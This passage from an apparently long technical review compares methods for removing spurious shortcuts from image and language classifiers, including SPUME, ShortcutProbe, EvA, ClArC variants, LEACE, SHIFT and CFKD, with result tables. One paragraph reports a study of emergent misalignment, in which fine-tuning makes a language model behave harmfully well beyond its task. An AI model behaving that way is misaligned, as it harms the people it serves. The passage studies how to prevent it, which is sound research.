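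A second difficulty arises when a group is empty, because SPUME sets an attribute's score to zero in a class if every image of that class has the attribute or none does. If all cancerous images are purple, colour therefore scores zero in that class, although the correlation is as strong as it can be. Colour can still score highly in the healthy class if that class contains both colours.

SPUME uses the scores to train the network through meta-learning, which repeatedly sets a small learning task and adjusts the network so that what it learns from one set of examples works on another. SPUME chooses the two sets so that they contain different spurious correlations. For the tissue images, the first set could contain pink images of healthy tissue and purple images of cancerous tissue, and the second could have the colours swapped. A network that learns the colour rule from the first set does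 badly on the second, so training moves it towards features that work on both.

Zheng and colleagues report that, on five benchmark datasets, SPUME was more robust than the methods they compared it with. But like Group DRO, it learns from counterexamples, and in the tissue data the second set would have to reuse the same sixteen images. SPUME can also find only what the captions describe. A general captioning model might describe a slide as purple, but it would miss the hidden messages that Dreyer and colleagues put in their skin-lesion images. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that captioning models may perform poorly on specialised images.

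### Searching the activations for shared errors

A year later, the same researchers proposed *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025), a method that does not need to describe the feature in words. It starts from the idea that images of different classes may share a spurious feature when they receive the same prediction. If a network classifies some healthy purple images as cancerous, the purple cast is one thing they have in common with the images that really are cancerous.

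ShortcutProbe represents the shared features as a small set of directions, the K columns of a matrix A. The matrix P = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ projects the activations a(x) onto those directions. For each class, the method collects images that the network correctly assigned to it and images that the network wrongly assigned to it. It keeps the network fixed and chooses A to minimise

average loss of the prediction from P a(x) + η × average |P a(x) − a(x)|²

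where the target in the first term is the class that the network predicted. The first term looks for directions that are enough to reproduce the network's predictions, including its mistakes. The second keeps the projection close to the original activations, and η sets how much this counts.

The method then retrains only the last layer, using the true classes, to minimise

λ × (loss from a(x)) / (loss from P a(x))

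This loss rewards the classifier for predicting well from the full activations and badly from the suspected shortcuts. λ multiplies the whole ratio, so it changes the size of the training steps but not the location of the minimum.

A classifier that ignores the shortcuts and assigns two classes equal probabilities has a loss of log 2, or 0.69, on the projected activations. One that uses the shortcuts in the opposite way can have a much higher loss, which makes the ratio smaller. The objective can therefore reward a classifier for reversing the shortcuts, as SCER can, although the loss in the numerator limits this.

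The search can also pick up core features. For example, a model might misclassify a healthy image because its dense, inflamed tissue looks like a tumour. The directions that image shares with cancerous images would then include some that are useful for diagnosis.

The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs. CheXpert contains chest X-rays, with race and gender as the spurious attributes. The best competing method was DFR with class labels instead of group labels in four cases, and AFR on CelebA. AFR gives more weight to examples that the original network fits poorly.

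| Data | Standard training | Best rival | ShortcutProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.3% | 90.3% | 90.8% |
| CelebA | 45.6% | 77.8% | 83.4% |
| CheXpert | 22.0% | 72.7% | 75.0% |
| MultiNLI | 67.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% |
| CivilComments | 58.5% | 76.6% | 79.9% |

ShortcutProbe did best on all five datasets, but its lead on Waterbirds is smaller than the variation between runs. It also reached 90.5% on NICO, a set of animal photographs whose test images show unfamiliar surroundings, compared with 86.2% for the next-best method.

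On CheXpert, the retraining still helped when Zheng and colleagues replaced the learned directions with random ones, which raises doubts about their explanation. Removing the shortcut term altogether gave the worst result, so the term is useful, but part of the benefit does not depend on finding the right feature.

Instead of attribute labels, ShortcutProbe needs class-labelled images that the network has not trained on. Zheng and colleagues used half of the validation set for this and the other half to choose settings. When they used training images on Waterbirds, accuracy barely improved, because the network already classified most of them correctly. The tissue network would have the same problem, since it made no training errors and only two validation errors. When there are too few errors, ShortcutProbe treats the highest-loss half of each class as misclassified, but for the tissue network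 most of that half would be ordinary images.

### Using a small unbiased set to choose which activations to erase

If a small set of data without the spurious correlation is available, it can be used to find activations that behave differently when the correlation is absent. *Erasing Spurious Correlations with Activations* (He, Xu and Yao, 2025) does this with a method called EvA. EvA first uses the set to decide which weights to remove, whereas DFR fits the whole last layer to such a set.

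For each class k and activation i, EvA compares the activation's values in the training images of that class with its values in the unbiased images:

consistency(i, k) = −(distance between the two distributions)

The distance is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount the values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. An activation that responds to purple would usually be high for cancerous training images but lower for an unbiased set of cancerous images, half of which are pink. EvA sets that class's weights from the least consistent activations to zero and retrains its other weights on the unbiased set. Setting a weight to zero has the same effect as putting an infinitely strong penalty on it.

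A second version needs no unbiased images to find suspects. It scores each activation by how much it contributes to the network's confidence:

evidence energy(i, k) = average of −p_k × W_ki × (value of activation i)

where p_k is the predicted probability of class k and W_ki is the weight from activation i to that class. Strong evidence gives a very negative score, and EvA erases the activations with the lowest scores before retraining the rest on the original training data. The reasoning is that spurious features are often easier to learn than core ones, so the network's most confident evidence is likely to be spurious. He and colleagues prove only that, in a simplified model, the more spurious of two activations has a better than even chance of getting the lower score. If the core feature is the easier one, the method could erase it instead.

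He and colleagues tested EvA on digits where colour predicted the class in every training image. With the digit as the target, standard training classified 56.0% of digits correctly once colour no longer predicted the digit, compared with 97.3% for EvA. The network had therefore learned the digits' shapes without seeing a counterexample, much as Kirichenko and colleagues found with Waterbirds.

They also report that the version that uses unbiased data needs only 40% as much of it as earlier methods. On BAR, a set of photographs of human actions with misleading backgrounds, it improved accuracy by 6.2% relative to the best earlier method. The version without unbiased data improved on earlier Waterbirds results by 4–5% in relative terms, with about ten minutes of training.

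These savings may not be enough for the tissue images. Waterbirds has about 1,200 validation images, and He and colleagues took the unbiased set from half of them, so 40% of that set could still be up to 240 images. A balanced tissue set has 32, or 16 per class. Suppose colour shifts the activations by a total of 5, as in the earlier illustration, and each activation has a standard deviation of 1. If the shift is spread evenly over 512 activations, each activation's mean would differ by only 0.11 between the unbiased and the training images of a class, well below the sampling error of about 0.25. If the shift is concentrated in 25 activations, the difference would be 0.48, and many of the 25 would stand out.

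Even the version that finds suspects without unbiased data uses such data for one setting, because He and colleagues choose the share of activations to erase by comparing accuracy on unbiased images. Counterexamples also made up 25% of their Waterbirds validation images but only 5% of the training images, so the validation set contained more information about the spurious feature than a random sample of the training data would. ShortcutProbe's result on Waterbirds may have benefited from the same difference. In CelebA, counterexamples are about equally rare in the training set (0.8%) and the validation set (0.9%), so ShortcutProbe's improvement there is better evidence that a method can work without a specially balanced validation set, although the nearly 20,000 validation images still include about 180 counterexamples.

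## Removing the direction instead of penalising it

EvA erases individual activations that look suspect. One can similarly delete any direction h from the activations, so that the later layers cannot use it. Deletion has no penalty strength to tune and sometimes needs no training, but it can ruin a network if the later layers are not retrained.

### Deleting before fitting and after fitting

Let h have length 1. Deleting it replaces the activations a with a − (h · a)h. A linear model with weights w then computes

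w · a − (h · a)(h · w) = (w − (h · w)h) · a

The vector in brackets has no component along h, whatever w is. Fitting the model after the deletion therefore finds the best weights that satisfy h · w = 0. The penalty λ(h · w)² gives the same predictor when λ is infinite, because any other weights would make the penalty infinite.

Deleting h from a model that already has its weights is different. If the original weights are w₀, they become w₀ − (h · w₀)h, whereas an infinite penalty gives

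w₀ − (h · w₀) Σ⁻¹h / (hᵀΣ⁻¹h)

The factor Σ⁻¹ adjusts the other weights to make up for the loss. In the earlier example with one core and one spurious input, fitting with both inputs gives weights of 0.21 and 0.61. Deleting the spurious input before fitting gives 0.50 and 0, and deleting it afterwards gives 0.21 and 0. In this example, the two resulting models make the same predictions because their scores always have the same sign, and both classify 84% of images correctly.

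Deletion is harmless only if it sets the spurious input to the midpoint between the two colours. Setting it to −1, the average for pink images, makes the original model compute 0.21x₁ − 0.61, which classifies nearly every healthy image correctly but only 3% of the cancerous ones. Refitting would correct this by changing the constant offset.

The other weights can also depend on the deleted input. Suppose the thickness of the tissue slice, with variance 1, adds to the spurious second input, and a third input measures thickness alone. The fitted weights are then 0.21, 0.61 and −0.61, because the third input cancels the thickness in the second. Setting the second input to zero leaves nothing to cancel, so the third adds only noise and accuracy falls to 63%. Refitting reduces the third weight to zero and restores accuracy to 84%.

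In a network with nonlinear later layers, deletion and an infinite gradient penalty are no longer equivalent. The penalty controls the slope only at the training images, but deletion makes the output constant along h everywhere. The penalty therefore allows a term such as 3t² − 2t³, whose slope is zero at both colours, while deletion removes its effect.

### Two ways to fix the component

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, introduced two methods that edit the activations at a chosen layer. Both replace the component along h with that of a reference point z and leave everything perpendicular to h unchanged:

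a′(x) = a(x) + (h · z − h · a(x)) h

In Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC), z is the average activation vector of examples without the spurious feature. The edit becomes a permanent part of the network, which needs no retraining. In Augmentative Class Artifact Compensation (A-ClArC), z is the average activation vector of examples with the feature. A-ClArC applies the edit only while fine-tuning the later layers, so that the feature appears in every class and no longer predicts a particular one.

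P-ClArC deletes the component along h after fitting. It assumes that clean examples hardly vary along h and that the network represents everything useful in perpendicular directions. Fine-tuning is needed when the later layers also use the component for something else, such as setting a threshold or cancelling thickness, or when they give the core features too little weight. Anders and colleagues acknowledge that P-ClArC suppresses a feature rather than unlearning it, because the weights never adapt. Retraining the later layers with the projection in place would turn the method into deletion before fitting.

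The effect of A-ClArC depends on how many images it edits. Suppose it gives the purple value to a random half of the 800 tissue images. Of the 600 images that are now purple, 66% show cancer, down from 98%, so purple is now weak evidence of cancer. But 98% of the 200 remaining pink images are healthy, so pink predicts the diagnosis as well as before.

Editing every image has a different drawback, which is that training doesn't push the weight along h to zero. The component along h is constant throughout fine-tuning, so for a linear last layer the gradient along h is a multiple of the gradient for the offset. The old weight takes effect again once the edits stop. Dreyer and colleagues, who describe A-ClArC as editing every image, warn that it may unlearn a feature only partially because it regularises the network indirectly.

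Neither method can treat classes differently, because the network computes every class score from the same edited activations. In the test with timestamps on ImageNet photographs, both methods lowered VGG-16's accuracy on classes such as "digital clock". RR-ClArC avoided this loss by penalising only the tench score.

### The first tests of both methods

Anders and colleagues first coloured 20% of the training images of one handwritten digit. The networks were about 99% accurate on ordinary test images, but some fell to about 10% when every test image had that colour. Fine-tuning with 20% of the images of every digit coloured brought all the networks close to their ordinary accuracy. This version of A-ClArC edits images rather than activations, so it in effect creates the missing counterexamples.

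For features that are hard to paint into an image, they tested the corrections by adding the direction h to the activations. In one set of skin-lesion images, coloured plasters appear only beside benign moles. Adding the plaster direction at an intermediate layer of a VGG-16 lowered the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.30, and P-ClArC raised it to 0.96. This recovery is weak evidence that P-ClArC would work on real plasters, because projection gives exactly the same result for activations a and a + ch, whatever the number c. It would undo the addition even if h had nothing to do with plasters. The 0.96 does show that the projection barely changed the predictions for the original images.

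The test on photographs of faces used a naturally occurring feature, shirt collars, which a network for predicting gender had learned to associate with men. Anders and colleagues computed the collar direction from photographs of men only, and a direction from one class does not always fit the other. At the layer where the direction seemed most accurate, P-ClArC corrected 8.4% of the errors on men and turned 0.4% of the correct predictions into errors. For women, the figures were 3.1% and 0.9%. The network started out 94% accurate, so if its error rate was the same for both genders, P-ClArC made about two corrections and eight new errors per thousand women. In one photograph of a woman, the method treated a pearl necklace as a collar.

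Anders and colleagues took the direction h from a support vector machine, which makes the problem worse. In Dreyer and colleagues' measurements on VGG-16, such vectors were more than 53° from the true shift, and deleting a direction 53° away leaves 80% of the shift's length. Deleting a signal CAV within 26° of the shift leaves at most 44%.

### Where projection without retraining fails

Dreyer and colleagues included both methods in their comparison on four datasets, using signal CAVs throughout. Each cell gives the percent accuracy on the clean test set, then on the biased one.

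| Data | Network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | A-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone Age | VGG-16 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.9 / 77.4 | 77.8 / 69.0 |
| Bone Age | ResNet-18 | 75.1 / 46.3 | 75.0 / 70.7 | 74.8 / 57.4 |
| Bone Age | EfficientNet-B0 | 78.2 / 44.3 | 65.2 / 35.1 | 78.0 / 54.2 |
| ISIC | VGG-16 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 |
| ISIC | ResNet-18 | 81.8 / 56.8 | 60.8 / 59.9 | 77.1 / 65.0 |
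| ISIC | EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2 / 62.9 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 77.7 / 72.8 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 68.7 / 43.5 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 67.7 / 60.9 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 66.7 / 52.9 | 67.0 / 61.7 | 65.0 / 63.3 |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet-B0 | 73.9 / 53.2 | 74.1 / 54.6 | 71.4 / 69.9 |
| CelebA | VGG-16 | 93.7 / 82.8 | 56.6 / 60.8 | 93.0 / 90.4 |
| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 96.8 / 58.3 | 96.5 / 64.4 | 96.1 / 62.9 |
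| CelebA | EfficientNet-B0 | 96.6 / 58.3 | 96.8 / 55.0 | 96.7 / 60.6 |

P-ClArC is unpredictable. In eight cases it changed clean accuracy by about a percentage point or less, and on the X-rays with VGG-16 it almost matched RR-ClArC without retraining for the correction. In the other four cases clean accuracy fell by 13 to 65 points. It dropped from 93.7% to 56.6% for VGG-16 on CelebA and from 84.2% to 19.7% for EfficientNet-B0 on the skin lesions.

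The linear example suggests how this could happen. If h overlaps with features that the later layers need, giving every image the same value along h can push most predictions towards one class. A-ClArC, which does retrain the later layers, raised accuracy on the biased images in all twelve cases and lowered clean accuracy by at most 6.5 points. RR-ClArC did at least as well as both other methods on the biased images in every case.

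P-ClArC is still worth trying because it takes few resources, which is partly why Delzer and Bender chose to test it. A drop like the one to 19.7% is also easy to notice, since it shows up on ordinary validation images without any counterexamples.

### Erasing a feature with a guarantee

P-ClArC uses h both to measure how much colour an image contains and to subtract it. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues introduced in *LEACE* (2023), uses a different vector for each job. Let δ be the average activation vector of purple images minus that of pink ones, μ the overall average, and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. For a feature with two values, their formula reduces to

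a′ = a − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

The fraction estimates the image's colour as a linear classifier would, taking account of distractors, and LEACE subtracts that multiple of δ. In the thickness example, with δ and Σ computed from images that share a diagnosis and μ from all images, LEACE estimates colour as the second input minus the third. Subtracting this estimate from the second input leaves only thickness, and the third weight cancels that as before. Accuracy is 84% without any refitting, compared with 63% for plain projection.

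Belrose and colleagues prove that after this edit, no linear predictor of colour has a lower expected loss than a constant guess. This holds for any convex loss, including cross-entropy and squared error. LEACE makes the average activations of purple and pink images equal, so any linear score has the same average for both colours. With a convex loss, variation around that average can only raise the expected loss. LEACE also makes the smallest mean squared change to the activations of all linear edits with this property.

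However, a nonlinear layer can still detect colour when the averages are equal, for the same reason that MMD with a linear kernel can miss colour. Belrose and colleagues also apply LEACE at each layer of a network in turn, but each step removes only linear information.

Even a linear score can remain informative, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose a score is 0 for all pink images, 1 for 90% of purple ones and −9 for the rest. Both colours average 0, yet a threshold at 0.5 identifies the colour correctly in 95% of a balanced sample. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can also rank one group above the other most of the time when their averages are equal.

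A more serious problem arises when the feature and the label are correlated. If every cancerous image is purple and every healthy one pink, the colour and diagnosis labels are identical, so erasing colour also erases all linear information about the diagnosis.

In the two-input example at 98% agreement, the covariance of the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with colour is 0.96w₁ + w₂. A score that satisfies the guarantee by being uncorrelated with colour must have w₂ = −0.96w₁, so it still depends heavily on colour, but in reverse. The best such classifier is right for 51% of images where colour agrees with the diagnosis and for 96% of counterexamples.

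*Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes this global condition from one that applies separately within each value of the task label. In the example, the within-label condition forces w₂ to zero, which gives the 84% classifier again. The paper also discusses SPLINCE, which keeps LEACE's guarantee and preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label. SPLINCE would not help here, because every refitted classifier that meets the global condition has the same proportions. The same-class rule for CAVs matters just as much for erasure and has the same drawback, because the average for healthy purple images still comes from eight examples.

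### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In language models, the directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the model's activations as a sum of many fixed directions, only a few of which are active at a time. It learns these directions, called features, without class or attribute labels, and people can often tell what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it.

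In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used such features in a method called SHIFT. They tested it on telling professors from nurses in short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so there were no counterexamples. A CAV for gender computed from these data would be identical to one for profession.

They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and then proceeded as follows:

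1. For each feature, they estimated how much the classifier's loss on the training biographies would change if the feature were zero. They approximated this from gradients, because switching off every feature in turn would take too long. This left 67 features with a large effect.
2. They inspected each of the 67 by hand, looking at the passages of general text that activated it most and at the words whose predicted probability changed most without it. They judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, such as features that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.
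3. They set those 55 features to zero inside the language model.
4. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies.

The table gives results on balanced test data, where a classifier that ignores gender should match the gender label 50% of the time.

| Method | Accuracy for profession | Agreement with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
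| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Concept bottleneck probing, the main alternative to SHIFT, trains a classifier only on how similar a text's activations are to a list of concept vectors. SHIFT's worst-group accuracy was 8 points higher before retraining and 21 points higher afterwards. With retraining, SHIFT came within 3 points of a classifier trained on balanced data, although it used no labelled counterexamples.

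Retraining raised worst-group accuracy by 13 points, as expected if the remaining weights needed to adjust. Agreement with gender fell slightly, so too little gender information seems to have remained for the classifier to use. Retraining could have restored its reliance on gender, because gender still predicted every training label and the autoencoders miss 1–15% of the variance in the activations.

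The choice of features is the part most open to doubt. The researchers who judged them knew that gender was the planted shortcut, and a reader without that knowledge might hesitate over some features. But their choices did as well in overall accuracy as features selected with balanced labels, and better in the worst group. The type of unit mattered too. Marks and colleagues gave up on a version of SHIFT that used individual neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

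SHIFT also depends on good autoencoders for the model, which take a lot of compute to train. This evidence comes from one pair of professions and one small model. Language models also represent gender in many recognisable ways, whereas a hospital's colour cast might not correspond to any feature that a pathologist could pick out.

### Projecting directions out during fine-tuning

SHIFT corrects a classifier that has already learned the shortcut. Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) instead projects chosen directions out of a language model's activations during fine-tuning, so the model has to fit the new data without them. This is close to deleting the directions before fitting. If the projection stops when training ends, the model's original weights along them take effect again, but the model has not learned from the fine-tuning data to use those directions for the new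 task.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) applies the same kind of projection to broad misalignment, in which some fine-tuning produces harmful behaviour well beyond the task in the training data. Projecting a particular set of directions out of the activations at every step of fine-tuning prevented this. Projecting out the same number of random directions at the same layers left the rate of misalignment at 27.5%, almost identical to the rate without projection.

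Applying the projection to the weight gradient instead of the activations changed nothing, possibly because the model already had the directions before fine-tuning and could learn to activate them more strongly through other weight changes.

The random control is weaker than it looks because the chosen directions may carry a much larger share of the model's activity than random ones. The chosen directions also overlap with the direction representing the model's usual assistant role, with an average cosine of 0.565. The projection could therefore work by weakening the assistant's behaviour in general, just as erasing colour can also erase information needed for the diagnosis. The paper cites Drake and Eberstadt (2026), who found that broad misalignment fell in models of two other sizes, using size-matched random controls and a different fine-tuning method.

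## Tests with few or no counterexamples

Most of the results so far come from data with far more than eight counterexamples per group, or from features that researchers inserted into a single class. Delzer and Bender tried five corrections on the nine networks in the first table above, including those trained on tissue images. Their results show how a gradient penalty compares with the usual remedies when counterexamples are very scarce.

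### Five corrections for the same nine networks

Each method started from the same trained ResNet-18, so the original network cannot explain differences in the results. Each minority group had 8 training and 2 validation images, except in the follicle data, where the groups were larger. Squares had 1,600 test images, the tissue data 6,800 and the smiling faces 19,400, each split evenly between the four groups. The hair data had 20,260 test images, but only 165 in the smallest group. The follicle test set had only about 150 images, so a single image could change a small group's accuracy by several percentage points.

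Group DRO normally trains a network from scratch, but here it continued training the existing one. For P-ClArC, Delzer and Bender fine-tuned the later layers after projecting out the direction, and chose the number of epochs by average group accuracy on the validation images. The last method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), generates new counterexamples and has a teacher label them. It needs no attribute labels, whereas the other four methods used the true attribute labels.

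Each cell gives average group accuracy in percent, followed by worst-group accuracy. The last row contains simple averages over the nine settings.

| Data | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
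| Smiling faces, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling faces, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
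| Tissue, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Ovarian follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Average | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

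RR-ClArC raised average group accuracy by a mean of 14 points, compared with 7 for Group DRO and 4 for DFR. It beat Group DRO and P-ClArC in eight of the nine settings and DFR in seven. CFKD did best overall, but its mean lead over RR-ClArC was 5 points on average group accuracy and only 3 on worst-group accuracy.

Delzer and Bender trained one original network per setting and report no repeated runs or error bars. The tissue test set is large enough that sampling error in a group's accuracy is only about one point, so most of the uncertainty comes from training and the choice of settings. An earlier paper from the same research group, *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025), suggests how large this uncertainty could be. It reports an average group accuracy of 71.9% for DFR on tissue images with the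 same imbalance, almost 9 points higher than in the table, although the uncorrected network scored 55.3% in both papers. Most of the other figures are identical in the two papers, so the earlier one does not independently confirm the later one.

Small gaps in a single row therefore mean little. RR-ClArC's consistent lead over Group DRO is more informative, although the symmetric and asymmetric versions of a dataset are not fully independent tests.

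### Where the penalty helped

On the symmetric tissue images, RR-ClArC raised average group accuracy from 55.3% to 81.3% and worst-group accuracy from 9.2% to 68.7%, both the best results in that row. Eight counterexamples per minority group were therefore enough to find a useful direction, although the earlier illustration suggested that a direction estimated from so few could be far from the true one.

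The change in average group accuracy ranged from a gain of 28.5 points on symmetric Squares to a loss of 0.3 on the asymmetric tissue images. The smallest gain was 1.8 points, on the symmetric hair data. In the two weakest cases, the average barely changed because the penalty improved accuracy on the group that originally did worst, while the other three groups lost accuracy overall. On the symmetric hair data, the worst group gained at least 17.6 points and the others together lost at least 10.4. On the asymmetric tissue images, the worst group gained at least 12.8 points and the others together lost at least 14.0.

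A single direction estimated from eight unusual images could easily miss some of the many cues that indicate gender. Only CFKD raised average group accuracy on the hair data by more than 2.4 points.

In the asymmetric data, one class has 200 training images with each attribute value, so it should give a better estimate of the direction. RR-ClArC removed a larger share of the error in the asymmetric version of three datasets: 76% compared with 58% for Squares, 52% compared with 36% for smiling faces, and 10% compared with 7% for hair colour. For the tissue images, it removed a smaller share in the asymmetric version. P-ClArC reached 81.5% on the asymmetric tissue images, so a usable direction probably existed. However, Delzer and Bender tuned the choice of class used to compute the direction, so they may not have used the class with plenty of examples. With only two validation images in a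 minority group, they could also have missed a better setting.

The comparison with Group DRO on symmetric Squares shows that the extra information in a direction can help preserve accuracy on the majority groups. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 50.3%, but average group accuracy reached only 61.3%. Accuracy on the two majority groups, which the original network classified almost perfectly, therefore averaged at most 72%. In plots, Group DRO's boundary is irregular and bends around parts of the minority groups. RR-ClArC had a similar worst-group accuracy, 53.6%, but its boundary was smoother and the majority groups lost little accuracy. On asymmetric Squares, RR-ClArC's boundary was close to the correct one.

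P-ClArC improved average group accuracy in every setting, without the collapses that Dreyer and colleagues found. In a linear model, fitting after deletion, as P-ClArC does, gives the same result as RR-ClArC with an infinitely strong penalty. RR-ClArC can also use a weaker penalty, which is useful if the estimated direction overlaps with a core feature. It also trained for longer, sometimes over 200 epochs compared with at most 25 for P-ClArC.

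### Why DFR had so little to learn from

In most settings, the original network already classified all of DFR's fine-tuning images correctly. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, an image's contribution to the gradient for each class's weights is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class, so images that the network classifies correctly and confidently contribute very little.

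Suppose the difference between the correct class's score and the other class's score comes only from colour and memorised details. For a majority image, colour contributes 7 and memorised details contribute nothing. For a counterexample, colour contributes −7 and memorised details contribute 14. The difference is 7 for both images, so the probability p of the correct class is 0.9991 and the factor 1 − p is 0.0009. Balancing the groups changes almost nothing because the network is equally confident on both.

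A penalty on the colour direction is large in this example because colour strongly affects the score, whether or not the predictions are right. If the penalty removes the contribution of colour, the score difference for majority images falls to 0 and p falls to 0.5. Each of these images then contributes about 550 times as much to the gradient as before. The ordinary loss now pushes the network to classify the 784 majority images in another way, such as by the visible signs of cancer. The network could also memorise these images, but it would have to memorise hundreds instead of sixteen.

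The results partly support this explanation. DFR's largest gain, 10.2 points, was on the follicles, where the original network was only 81.6% accurate on the images used for fine-tuning. It gained 6.2 points on the symmetric smiling faces, where the network had also failed to fit most of the counterexamples. On symmetric Squares and both versions of the hair data, where training accuracy was 100%, DFR gained a point or less. But it gained 7.9 and 6.4 points on the tissue images, which the network had also fitted perfectly. A prediction can be correct without being confident, so perfect accuracy does not always mean a negligible loss. The follicles also had 93 images per group, so DFR had more information there as well as a larger loss.

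Delzer and Bender suggest that DFR's restriction to the last layer also matters, because simple features such as brightness may be easier to separate in earlier layers. DFR also had to reuse training images, so the comparison probably underestimates how well it would perform with the held-out images that Kirichenko and colleagues recommend.

Group DRO also started from a very low loss. Its strong weight decay may have helped by shrinking the weights, which makes the predictions less confident and raises the loss. It also updated every layer and used all the training images. It improved average group accuracy in all nine settings but often needed several hundred epochs and sometimes more than a thousand.

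### Generating the missing counterexamples

CFKD uses counterfactual explanations, which are realistic versions of an image with a small change that alters the network's prediction. A network that relies on colour may change its prediction for healthy pink tissue if the tissue is recoloured purple. A pathologist would still call the tissue healthy, so the altered image can serve as a new counterexample.

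In the comparison, CFKD worked as follows:

1. Delzer and Bender trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on the same biased images as the classifier.
2. They used it to produce four altered versions of every training and validation image, each meant to change the classifier's prediction.
3. A teacher judged whether the true class had changed.
4. If it had not, they added the altered image to the data with its original label. They discarded the other altered images.
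5. They fine-tuned the classifier's last layer on the enlarged dataset for up to 20 epochs.

The generator, called the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, computes its changes from a copy of the classifier with smoother gradients. This makes it less likely to produce meaningless noise that fools the classifier. It is also designed to change one feature at a time, and it prevents later versions of an image from repeating an earlier change.

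CFKD can be used without knowing which feature is spurious, because the classifier's mistakes reveal it. It can also work when both minority groups are empty. Bender and colleagues tested this on Squares and the smiling faces by making the spurious feature agree with the class in every training image. CFKD still improved the networks. RR-ClArC could not run, because it needs both attribute values within a class to compute a direction, and no class contained both.

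On the asymmetric tissue images, however, CFKD left average group accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. The generated images looked plausible to Delzer and Bender, who could not work out what had gone wrong. On the symmetric tissue images, CFKD had a worst-group accuracy of 45.9%, compared with 68.7% for RR-ClArC.

### How much of CFKD's lead comes from the teacher

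The teacher in these tests was a second network rather than a person, and Delzer and Bender trained it on data with four equally sized groups. CFKD therefore had indirect access to many counterexamples that were not available to the other methods. Anyone with such data for a real task could train the classifier on it directly.

The teacher stands in for an expert who can classify even unusual images correctly. A pathologist could plausibly do this with real slides, but here the expert would have to judge about 4,000 generated ones. Bender and colleagues tested a human teacher on Squares, and human feedback helped, but less than feedback from the network. In that test, background and class agreed in 80% of images rather than 98%, and comparing the brightness of squares takes much less expertise than diagnosing cancer.

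Bender and colleagues also tested a teacher that answered at random. It reduced the classifier to chance, so the improvement depends on the teacher's knowledge and not on the extra images alone. CFKD also improved classifiers when the training data contained no spurious correlation. They take this as a sign that the teacher corrected reliance on other, unknown features, but it could instead have passed on more general knowledge from its own training data. Either way, part of the gain is unrelated to the named spurious feature, which is the only feature RR-ClArC is meant to correct for.

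CFKD also depends heavily on the generator. On the symmetric tissue images, it reached 78.7% with the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer but only 55.3%, 50.8% and 48.4% with three other generators, no better than the uncorrected network's 55.3%.

The other methods had some advantages. They received perfect attribute labels, and Delzer and Bender searched many more settings for RR-ClArC and P-ClArC than for CFKD. But Bender developed CFKD with other colleagues, and Delzer co-wrote the 2025 paper on it, so an independent comparison with human teachers would be better evidence that it outperforms the others.

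### Tissue images and a pretrained network

All nine networks in the comparison started from random weights, but in practice people often start from a network already trained on many images. Bender and colleagues tried this on the tissue data with UNI, a large model pretrained on pathology images. They again used 1,000 images, with colour matching the diagnosis in 98% of them. The table shows average group accuracy.

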